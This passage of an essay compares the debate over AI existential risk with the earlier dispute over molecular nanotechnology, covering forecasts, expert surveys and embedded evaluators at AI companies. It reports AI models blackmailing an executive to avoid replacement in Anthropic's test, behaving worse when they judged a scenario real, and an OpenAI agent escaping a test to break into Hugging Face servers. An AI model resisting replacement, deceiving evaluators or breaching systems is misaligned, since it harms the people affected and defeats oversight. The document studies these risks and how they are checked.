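The ribosome proved that a programmable molecular machine can exist in warm water, and Drexler's supporters cited it as evidence that dry machines made of diamond could work too. People use the human brain in a similar way in arguments about AI. It is made of ordinary matter and runs on about 20 watts, so no physical law forbids a machine that thinks as well as a person. But the brain doesn't show how to build such a machine, or that anyone could build a far better one. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose an AI that thinks 10,000 times as fast as we do, which is far more than the existence of brains shows to be possible. They may be right, but their case rests on comparing transistors with nerve cells.

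Some people who fear AI use human history as a second existence proof. On most continents, many large mammals died out when humans arrived, which suggests that a more intelligent species is dangerous to a less intelligent one. This is a fair warning, but those humans wanted meat and land, and some less intelligent species, such as rats, have thrived alongside us. Applying the example to AI requires showing that an AI would have goals that conflict with our survival. People usually argue for this with the hypothesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off.

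The likeness to nanotechnology is weaker than it was, because AI researchers no longer depend on the brain alone as evidence of what machines could do. In July 2025 AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Drexler never had a working machine of the kind he proposed that did even part of the proposed job. AI researchers still need the brain to support the claim that a machine could do everything a person can, and it supports that claim quite well, but it offers little support for claims about abilities beyond a person's.

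### "The merest moonshine"

Smalley's "never" had a famous precedent. On 11 September 1933 Lord Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, gave a talk in Leicester about splitting atoms. According to *Nature*, he warned anyone who hoped to get power this way that "such expectations are the merest moonshine". A biographer writes that he also believed people would probably never control atomic energy well enough to make it commercially valuable.

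Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany that spring, read about the talk in a London newspaper. As Szilard (1968), in *Reminiscences*, told it, he was crossing Southampton Row when he saw what might make Rutherford wrong. Suppose some element, when it absorbs one neutron, splits and gives off two. Those two can split two more atoms, which release four neutrons, and after n rounds there are

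N = 2ⁿ

neutrons. After 80 rounds, if none escaped, there would be about 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. The idea may not have come as suddenly as that. In another version, according to the BBC's *A Point of View*, Szilard worried at the problem for weeks and reached the answer in October.

Rutherford's general claim lasted nine years, until physicists achieved the chain reaction on 2 December 1942 (American Nuclear Society, *Anniversary*). His narrower claim, about beams of protons from a new accelerator, was sound, because the machine uses far more energy than it releases. The physics blog Backreaction (2011) compares getting energy that way to making antimatter at CERN and burning it in an engine. Rutherford knew that one route was hopeless and spoke as if he had ruled out the others. Smalley did the same when he argued that robot fingers would be too crowded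 and concluded that no assembler could work.

Szilard's own experience suggests that an idea is not likely to be good just because a great scientist calls it impossible. He first proposed beryllium, because its published mass suggested that it could break apart and release a neutron. But the calculation also depended on the published mass of helium, which was wrong, and beryllium turned out to be stable. He then wanted to test all 92 elements one by one but could interest nobody. Chemists in Berlin did not find that uranium splits until the end of 1938. If no element had behaved as he hoped, few people would now remember his idea or its dismissal.

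Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power as "moonshine" is remembered because he was wrong. If experts dismissed 100 proposals and three later worked, to use invented numbers, someone could write a book about those three, but a dismissed proposal would still have only a 3 per cent chance of working. Szilard's proposal stood out because it set an exact condition that a laboratory could check, namely that some element must emit more neutrons than it absorbs. Drexler's proposal had nothing so definite until his allies specified particular reactions to try. CBN's results are better evidence for it than any number of stories like Rutherford's.

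Yudkowsky and Soares draw on the same history in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an essay on their book's website. When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Enrico Fermi about chain reactions, Fermi replied "Nuts!", then explained that he meant a remote possibility, perhaps 10 per cent. Rabi told him that 10 per cent was not remote if they might die of it. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that a sufficiently remote danger would not be worth thinking about. They are less fair to Fermi when they treat his estimate as an error because the bomb turned out to be possible, since things with a 10 per cent chance should happen one time in ten. Their complaint that he had no physical argument for "Nuts!" is better, and they rightly credit him with changing his behaviour before anyone had proved him wrong.

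Both sides of the dispute over AI risk make claims of impossibility. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99 per cent, with Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who puts it at effectively zero. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) sets out the reasoning each man gave on a popular podcast.

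Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Such control would require the most complex software ever written to have no faults for a century or more, while it rewrote itself and hostile people interfered with it. No complex program has ever been free of faults for that long, and a single failure could leave no chance to recover.

The comparison is misleading, since conservation of energy forbids perpetual motion and no known law forbids controlling a machine. Yampolskiy also asks for a guarantee, as Jones did when he wanted a valve that kept out every stray molecule. If the chance of disaster in any year is p, the chance of getting through a century is

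(1 − p)¹⁰⁰

The chance of getting through a century without an AI catastrophe is 37 per cent if the annual risk is one per cent, and 99.9 per cent if it is one in 100,000. Yampolskiy is right that small risks add up, but he has not shown that the annual risk must be large.

LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and countermeasures to keep pace. He says a personal AI assistant will block manipulative messages as a spam filter blocks junk mail, and that new methods will spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. This is a reasonable forecast, but it can't justify putting the risk close to zero. People developed most countermeasures by learning from an earlier attack, and Yampolskiy argues that an AI attack may leave nobody to learn from it.

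### Who has to prove what

Disputes over AI risk, like those over molecular nanotechnology, involve disagreement about who bears the burden of proof. In the nanotechnology debate, Freitas and Merkle wanted critics to rule out every possible design, while a physicist at Nottingham wanted supporters to produce a "show-starter". On AI, Fisher and Severini conclude that anyone who calls a transformation inevitable bears a formidable burden, because the claim requires present trends to continue as well as superintelligence to be feasible. *Big bang, low bar* argues that people should need rather little evidence to take a possible catastrophe seriously, and that *Nature* could not have had the expertise to dismiss the danger as confidently as it did.

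These positions are compatible, because a claim can be too weak to believe and strong enough to investigate. How much proof someone should need depends on what they would do with it. A precaution is worth taking if

p × f × L > C

where p is the chance of the disaster, f is the fraction of that chance the precaution would remove, L is the loss and C is the cost. A few million pounds for testing AI systems passes easily even if p is small. Yudkowsky and Soares ask for much more, a worldwide halt to the development of more powerful AI, and so they need a much better case.

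Perhaps the strongest reply is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity did and to spread about as slowly, over decades, because organisations take time to change how they work. They think people can keep control of AI by familiar means such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. They also argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm if AI turned out to be normal, since restricting it to a few organisations would concentrate power and leave society with fewer defences. In terms of the formula, C may be very large and may include new dangers. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that L is everybody, and that nobody gets a second attempt.

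Neither side can win by placing the burden of proof on the other. In a 2023 project that brought the two camps together, a sceptic argued that the risk was low because many separate things would have to go wrong before everyone died. One of the worried participants replied that many separate things would have to go right for everyone to live. The estimate depends on which outcome is broken into steps. If there are five steps, each with a 70 per cent chance, all five happen about 17 per cent of the time. The risk of extinction is then 17 per cent if they are steps to extinction, and 83 per cent if they are steps to survival.

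The argument over who must prove what closely resembles the one over nanotechnology, although the roles are reversed. Drexler wanted funding for a machine nobody was building, so it was natural to ask him to show that it would work. AI companies already have funding and working systems. People who warn of danger can ask the companies to show that the next system is safe, and the companies can ask in return for proof that it isn't.

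### From "possible" to "soon"

Within about a page, Drexler went from arguing that assemblers were feasible to saying that they would arrive within his readers' lifetimes. In 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called superintelligence "in sight". Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasted his claim with a survey in which experts expected slower progress.

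The same survey's later results, from April and May 2026, show how easily the slide happens even among careful people. The median expert put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80 per cent. If it did arrive by then, the median expert gave even odds that it would come by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute shortened this in a heading to a median forecast that AGI will occur by 2050. But the condition matters:

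0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

So these experts gave AGI about a 20 per cent chance by 2039 and roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050, and the chance does not pass 50 per cent until the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they come from multiplying the medians of two separate answers. They put AGI soon enough to worry about, but they don't show that it is "in sight".

Some enthusiasts have seen little need for a timetable they could defend. In 1983 the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge treated the singularity as certain, but wrote that the process leading to it could not yet be predicted and was "not important". The American historian Henry Adams had made a similar prediction much earlier, according to Fisher and Severini. He extrapolated from the doubling of coal production and concluded that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Kurzweil based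 his forecast for nanotechnology on the same kind of exponential curve.

Trends in AI are better evidence than trends in coal, because they measure what the systems do. But people who forecast benchmark results well may not be as good at forecasting when AI will surpass humans. A group of forecasters registered predictions for 2025 with the AI Futures Project. The project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the group was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care. The group's median date for AI that beats people at every cognitive task was 2030. The project's organisers call it naive to trust that date because the group did well on benchmarks.

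People also make the opposite mistake of inferring "no need to think about it" from "not soon", as Smalley did with nanobots. A danger with a 20 per cent chance of arriving by 2039 leaves governments little more than a decade to prepare, and they have taken longer than that to deal with easier problems.

### Beliefs judged by their effects

In their dispute about chemistry, Smalley accused Drexler of scaring children. That was a reason to speak carefully, but it had no bearing on whether Drexler was right about the chemistry. The complaint that fear of extinction distracts people from present harms can be misused in the same way, if a critic treats the distraction as a sign that the fear is baseless.

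Both sides also question their opponents' motives. The investor Marc Andreessen has called people who fear AI naive ideologues or opportunists hoping to profit from regulation, while Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres have linked enthusiasm for advanced AI to an ideology friendly to authoritarian rule. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has attributed his own pessimism partly to being "mildly depressed". None of these claims is evidence about whether people could keep control of a superhuman machine.

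Fisher and Severini offer a better version. They point out that believing AGI is inevitable makes companies and governments hurry to build it first, so the belief helps to bring about what it predicts. They do not infer that the belief is false. The nanotechnology debate is only partly similar. Hardly any government believed Drexler enough to race, whereas a race to build AI is under way and could make the machines more dangerous if it leaves developers less time for safety.

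Szilard judged whether a nuclear chain reaction would work separately from how dangerous it would be. A novel by H. G. Wells had shown him what atomic bombs might do to cities, and that affected what he told people. He assigned his patent on the chain reaction to the British Admiralty so that it would stay secret.

### What people can test

For fifteen years Jones and Drexler's supporters argued over machine parts that nobody had made. People who disagree about AI can often wait a few months. In the 2022 tournament that asked about Bostrom, 169 people made forecasts, some of them experts and others "superforecasters", who have unusually good records in earlier contests. By 2025 there were answers to 38 of the 172 questions. The table gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI systems actually achieved, from Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right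 and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

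Doubts about what AI could do have continued to prove wrong in 2026. METR, which tests advanced AI systems, measures the longest software tasks that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. When the 2026 survey opened on 20 April, the record was an hour and a half, and members of the public expected it to reach three hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported three hours and six minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

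The tournament's forecasters were far too hopeful about green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so the results don't show that people simply underestimate technology. Superforecasters expected such machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, about thirty times the true amount. This error may hold a lesson for Drexler's followers, because these are physical machines that somebody has to build, pay for and install. The individual forecasters also did no better than a simple rule that every trend would continue.

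Wrong forecasts about AI capability are also weak evidence about its danger. Among the tournament's participants, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about human extinction. Someone who was surprised by the olympiad result may still be right that people will keep control of AI.

Researchers can test for danger more directly by watching how systems behave. In June 2025 Anthropic published an experiment in which 16 models from several developers handled email for fictional companies. In one scenario the emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace the model. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each produced a blackmail threat in 96 per cent of trials. The OpenAI model's escape from its test environment followed a year later. After such results, sceptics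 can no longer say that systems which deceive people or resist replacement exist only in thought experiments.

The results may not generalise, because Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model had few other ways to avoid replacement, and nobody had seen the same behaviour in ordinary use. But Claude threatened the executive 55 per cent of the time when it wrote that the situation was real, and less than 7 per cent of the time when it wrote that it was in a test. Critics therefore can't dismiss the threats as play-acting for the examiners, and good behaviour in a test may not continue outside it.

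Other claims about AI can't yet be tested because, like the claims about nanofactories in 2005, they concern systems nobody has built. No experiment has shown whether a superhuman AI would hide its aims until it was strong enough to win, whether it could kill everyone, or whether the methods that restrain today's models would restrain it. Yudkowsky and Soares think those methods can't be tested safely, since the first real trial would be on a machine able to defeat us. LeCun's network of protective assistants is also untested. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI will spread slowly is easier to check, but not with benchmark scores, because they argue that a system can do very well on a test without changing much in an office.

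### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

Open letters are a poor way to find out why people disagree. In May 2023 many leading AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Within two weeks the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, cited it as the view of the experts, although they were deeply divided. Drexler and Smalley's letters did go into detail, but Smalley based much of his reply on a misreading.

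That same spring, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what divides them. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe how 22 people spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating online. Every two weeks, each sceptic had a moderated call with one of the worried participants, and each had to summarise the other's views. The organisers counted only extinction or a collapse lasting a million years as an existential catastrophe.

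| | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters and 2 experts | 11 experts |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI replaces humans as the main force deciding the future | 2450 | 2045 |
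| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Hardly anyone changed their estimate much. Six of the worried participants lowered theirs, but three of them credited new attention from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4, which had nothing to do with the sceptics' arguments.

The project did more than the letters to help people understand each other. Sceptics and worriers gave much the same lists when asked for the best arguments on each side. They also agreed on more than a reader would guess from their headline figures. Both expected very powerful AI this century, and their estimates of severe harm over a thousand years were not far apart. They disagreed mostly about the speed of change. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone is hard. They also distrusted long chains of theoretical argument, which the worriers were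 readier to accept.

Participants then looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would bring the two sides closer. They forecast 33 of them, estimating how likely each event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The most useful crux was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A typical pair of opponents was 22.7 percentage points apart on the risk of catastrophe, and learning the answer was expected to narrow that gap to about 21.5 points, a reduction of about 5 per cent. Questions about the economy and most kinds of AI progress were expected to narrow it even less.

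Part of the reason is arithmetic. A consistent forecaster's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates she expects to hold later. If she now puts the risk at 0.1 per cent, the chance that she will ever raise it to 1 per cent or more can be at most

0.1 ÷ 1 = 10 per cent

If a confident sceptic expected new evidence to raise her estimate of the risk on average, her estimate should already be higher. So she can't expect the answer to any question to change her mind much, though it still might. The sceptics told Rosenberg and colleagues that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory would, and the tests of the past two years are demonstrations of that kind.

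The two sides also looked for different evidence. The worried participants cared most about progress in controlling AI, while the sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and visible attempts by AI to gain power. Evidence that settled one group's doubts might therefore not change the other group's views. Both groups said they would take notice if people they respected changed their minds, which may be sensible, or may show how much such opinions depend on the opinions of peers.

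The project was small, and most of the sceptics were skilled generalists, not specialists in AI. Its funder, Open Philanthropy, also helped to choose the worried experts. But the finding that several sceptics were not reassured by their own figures deserves more attention than it got. One called a 1 per cent risk high, and another saw no reason for policy to depend on whether the chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying was 1 per cent or 25 per cent. So people whose estimates of the danger differ by a factor of more than a hundred may still want some of the same precautions.

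Later studies mostly agree about what divides the two sides. Koçak and colleagues used language models to compare what optimists and pessimists had said about existential risk on the Lex Fridman podcast. Claims about causes, such as whether a network of well-behaved AIs could make failures recoverable, accounted for 40 per cent of the basic disagreements, and forecasts for another 26 per cent. Disputes about present facts accounted for 19 per cent, though such facts made up nearly twice that share of the arguments. Clashes of values accounted for only 11 per cent. The podcast's guests are an unusual sample, and people may not disclose all their motives. But the result also fits the nanotechnology debate. Jones accepted Drexler's equation for a wobbling arm but disputed what would happen when somebody built the rest of the machine.

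The survey that contrasted Yampolskiy with LeCun found that experts who knew the least about AI safety were the least concerned. Learning about the subject may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to learn about it.

Expectations about the speed of progress also matter. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave AI a 2 per cent chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and 10 per cent if it is rapid. That fivefold difference is large for one person but small beside the gap in the 2023 project, where the worried participants' final estimate was about 170 times the sceptics'. Most of that gap would remain even if the two groups agreed completely about how fast AI will improve.

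Perhaps eight weeks of argument could never have settled the disagreement between the sceptics and worriers of 2023. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34 per cent said that somebody's beliefs had changed, 24 per cent said that nobody's had, and 41 per cent said the matter was too complicated for a plain answer. Some of them had run studies that showed when one side's theory held and when the other's did. The sceptics and worriers could not run such a study on a superintelligence, so they had to rely on each other's forecasts.

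## Do the institutions around AI behave as those around nanotechnology did?

The institutions around AI differ from those around nanotechnology more than the arguments do. Drexler's supporters had little money, hardly any laboratories and no product, so the people who ran the nanotechnology programme could ignore them without consequence. Some of the people who warn about AI run the companies that build it, and those companies decide how much of the evidence others can see.

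### Who holds the money

The American nanotechnology programme has spent a little over $45 billion since 2001 by the highest estimate, according to the essay *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* Investors put more than twice that into American AI companies in 2024 alone. Molecular manufacturing got almost none of the $45 billion, and Muehlhauser found that the field had survived largely on philanthropy.

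The essay argues that because the money was public, no investor was waiting for a return, and researchers could quietly drop the promise of tiny machines and go on making useful things. These included the quantum dots in television screens and the fatty particles that carry mRNA vaccines into cells. Neither needed an assembler, and companies could sell both without using the word "nanotechnology".

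AI companies would find it harder to drop their grandest promise, human-level AI. The field's founders put the idea of a thinking machine into its name in the 1950s, and ChatGPT is both the demonstration that made people believe in that idea and the product on sale. The essay predicts a "violent repricing" if the public stopped believing in human-level AI. That may be right about share prices, but it is less convincing about the products, since a program that writes good software is worth paying for even if superintelligence never follows.

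People who worry about AI also have far more money than people who worried about nanofactories. The testing organisation METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, about 87 times what the Foresight Institute took in during all of 2013. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay in September 2026 urging AI companies to slow down. Nobody with a comparable position in nanotechnology ever took Drexler's side.

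### What the incentives do to talk of danger

The promoters of nanotechnology had an incentive to call assemblers impossible. They feared that frightening stories would cost them their funding, and they lost nothing by making the claim because they were not building assemblers.

AI companies have been accused of both exaggerating danger and playing it down. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* could support the first accusation. It announced in September 2026 that the company's new model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which OpenAI defines as being able to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. This warning also advertises the model to customers who want powerful software. But under OpenAI's own rules, the rating also requires stronger safeguards, which cost money and annoy users.

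The second charge also has a good example. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that a confidential version was less definite. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR, which had read the confidential version, calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

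The public sentence was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But the difference is 1.5 per cent, much smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate, and a reader would naturally take "not yet" to mean there was some way to go. METR agreed with Anthropic, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

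The two charges are compatible, because a company gains both by describing its models as powerful in general and by finding that they fall just short of the specific threshold that would oblige it to act. Neither incentive explains everything, though, since Amodei made the acceleration of AI research his first concern in an essay published a month after the cautious sentence. As with Smalley, a motive is a reason to check the claim, but checking is harder here because the company holds the data.

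### Where the experts stand

Nobody seems to have surveyed chemists about molecular manufacturing. The closest things to a poll were the five people Open Philanthropy consulted, two of whom were Drexler and Phoenix, and the class of second-year students who voted on the letters.

In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran the largest of several surveys of AI researchers, with responses from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, at 5 per cent. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put it at 10 per cent or more. Most nevertheless thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

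These figures are imprecise. AI Impacts asked a separate, randomly chosen group how likely the same outcome was to result specifically from people's inability to control AI. That group's median was 10 per cent, twice as high, even though one route to a disaster cannot be likelier than all the routes together. Only about 15 per cent of the people invited took part, and those with strong views may have been keener to answer. The survey is good evidence that many AI researchers take the danger seriously, but not of how large the danger is. Experts consulted more recently by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a narrower disaster a chance of 2 to 10 per cent, depending on the speed of progress, which is roughly in line with the survey.

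The most eminent AI scientists disagree about its risks as widely as everyone else. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for the work on neural networks that made present AI possible. LeCun puts the risk of extinction at effectively zero. Hinton and Bengio signed the one-sentence 2023 statement about that risk, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In October 2025 the two scientists, but not the company heads, also signed a call to ban the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific agreement that it can be safe.

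In 2003 a reader who simply trusted the Nobel laureate would have sided with Smalley, and many did. That shortcut gives no answer for AI, because the three prizewinners disagree. Nor can anyone use boundary work to dismiss AI risk as unscientific without placing two of them outside science. Experience in building AI may not make someone good at forecasting its effects, just as Smalley made a bad argument about the fingers of molecular assemblers despite his long practice in chemistry.

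### Who checks the claims

The American committee of 2006 gave molecular manufacturing about three pages, reached no verdict and disbanded. The International AI Safety Report is a much larger effort. Bengio chairs it, about a hundred experts contribute, and some thirty governments, along with the UN, the EU and the OECD, nominate an advisory panel. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report summarises the evidence and does not recommend policies.

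The first edition was as inconclusive on the central question as the committee had been. It recorded that some experts thought a loss of control over AI was implausible, some thought it likely, and some thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. The newer arrangement has the advantage that the panel meets again when there is more evidence. Supporters of molecular manufacturing waited nine years for the next review, which came from a grantmaker rather than a reconvened committee.

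Governments also test AI systems themselves. Britain set up the first institute for this in November 2023. Two years later, the institute reported that it had found ways round the safeguards of every system it had tested. It also reported that its experts needed ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later. No committee on nanofactories could have produced such results, because there were no nanofactories to test. But the institute has no legal power to demand access to AI systems, so it depends on the companies' consent.

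Since the autumn of 2026, outside evaluators have worked inside the two leading American companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety evidence could help criminals or competitors, so the company lets a few outsiders see it and report their conclusions. The update also says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), six people from METR now have access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

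METR had already begun a study at Anthropic in August. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, and that METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

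METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up its competitors. The remaining evidence supports a wide range of conclusions. Scores on a combined index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4.

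Anthropic has measurements, but readers have to trust the few people who have seen them. *Nanosystems* presents almost the opposite difficulty. Anyone with a calculator can check how far the robotic arm Drexler designed would wobble, but nobody could measure the error rate of a machine that did not exist.

People disagree about whether METR deserves that trust. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers that METR is too small, too close to the company socially, and has no authority that Anthropic could not withdraw. METR had itself disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares an office building with some of them. METR relies on donations and has a policy on conflicts of interest, but an accountant with such friendships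 at a client might have to step aside. Gyges is plainly right about authority, because Anthropic can tell METR to leave, which a bank cannot do to its supervisor. The complaint about independence has looked somewhat weaker since November, when METR publicly contradicted Anthropic about the early-warning threshold.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". In November the company announced agreements with four organisations, which it listed in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work. The other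 two organisations, Apollo Research and Transluce, set out their terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator | Size or length | Access | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Similar to an employee's | Anthropic may redact non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved employees | OpenAI may request redactions. Apollo may use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
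| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, including their raw reasoning; selected internal tests | OpenAI may request redactions. Transluce may publish nothing about models that OpenAI has not released |

The last restriction matters considerably because the most capable models are often unreleased. The public will not see Transluce's full findings, but Transluce will give them to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody other than the company's managers will read them.

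Critics told NPR that this fell far short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, pointed out that none of the four evaluators could read the company's internal messages and only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The critics are right about the promise, because Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

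*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This is normal and sensible for a security flaw, but when the finding is that a model deceives people, the delay would also postpone bad news.

The most useful term in these agreements may be the right to report what is missing. Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, and Transluce will list what it asked for and did not get. Readers who know that a company withheld the key evidence can at least lower their confidence.

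### What happens to people who disagree

Drexler's opponents mocked him and kept his proposal out of the American programme, but they could not fire him, because he did not work for them. All his evidence was in a book that anyone could buy. The people best placed to criticise an AI company often work there, so it can fire them, and when they leave, they lose access to the evidence.

In early October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation found they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not say what the information was. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment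 to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also denied abandoning its safety commitments.

The researchers dispute this account. That July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and Korbak was its technical contact. He wrote that OpenAI said it fired him for how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. The three researchers say Balesni was careful to remove sensitive details before sharing anything, and Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking to the press and said they had followed the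 working norms of the time.

Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a rule about confidential material while doing what a safety researcher ought to do. Outsiders cannot tell, because OpenAI has not published the rule or details of the alleged breach. The researchers' other complaint does not depend on who is right. They argued that if conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal, everyone at the company has to guess what is allowed. Employees who have to guess will probably say less to outside evaluators, who need such conversations to learn what they have overlooked.

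The dissenters at OpenAI were still much better placed than Drexler's supporters. They could write to three oversight bodies, and the national press took up their case at once. They also had allies inside the company, where 394 employees had signed a petition in favour of pacing the development of AI. Scientists who believed in molecular manufacturing and wanted a university career had no comparable support from colleagues.

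### The warning about mirror life

Biologists have recently dealt with a dangerous technology that nobody has built, and they handled it quite differently. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right glove, but living things use only one form of each. Their proteins consist of "left-handed" amino acids, and their DNA contains "right-handed" sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms.

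In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that a mirror bacterium might be catastrophic. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules and use enzymes to cut up their proteins. Those enzymes would mostly fail on mirror proteins, as a right hand fails to fit a left glove. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check would struggle to attack mirror bacteria for the same reason. A mirror bacterium could not eat most sugars, but it could live on simpler nutrients that are identical to their own mirror images. Even a slow-growing one could spread widely if nothing could eat it or fight it off, so the danger does not depend on the copying speeds of grey goo.

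The scientists had a much better existence proof than Drexler had in the ribosome. The laws of physics treat a molecule and its mirror image almost exactly alike, so an ordinary bacterium is very strong evidence that a mirror-image one could live. They could also see a way to build one, because chemists had already made large mirror enzymes. They thought a complete organism was at least ten years away and would need a lot of money.

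They then recommended that nobody make mirror bacteria, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts, unless strong evidence emerged that the bacteria would be safe. Work on separate mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs, could continue. They judged that engineered safeguards of the kind the Foresight guidelines had recommended for replicators, such as dependence on an artificial nutrient, would be inadequate because someone could make a mistake or deliberately remove them.

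| | Molecular manufacturing | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|
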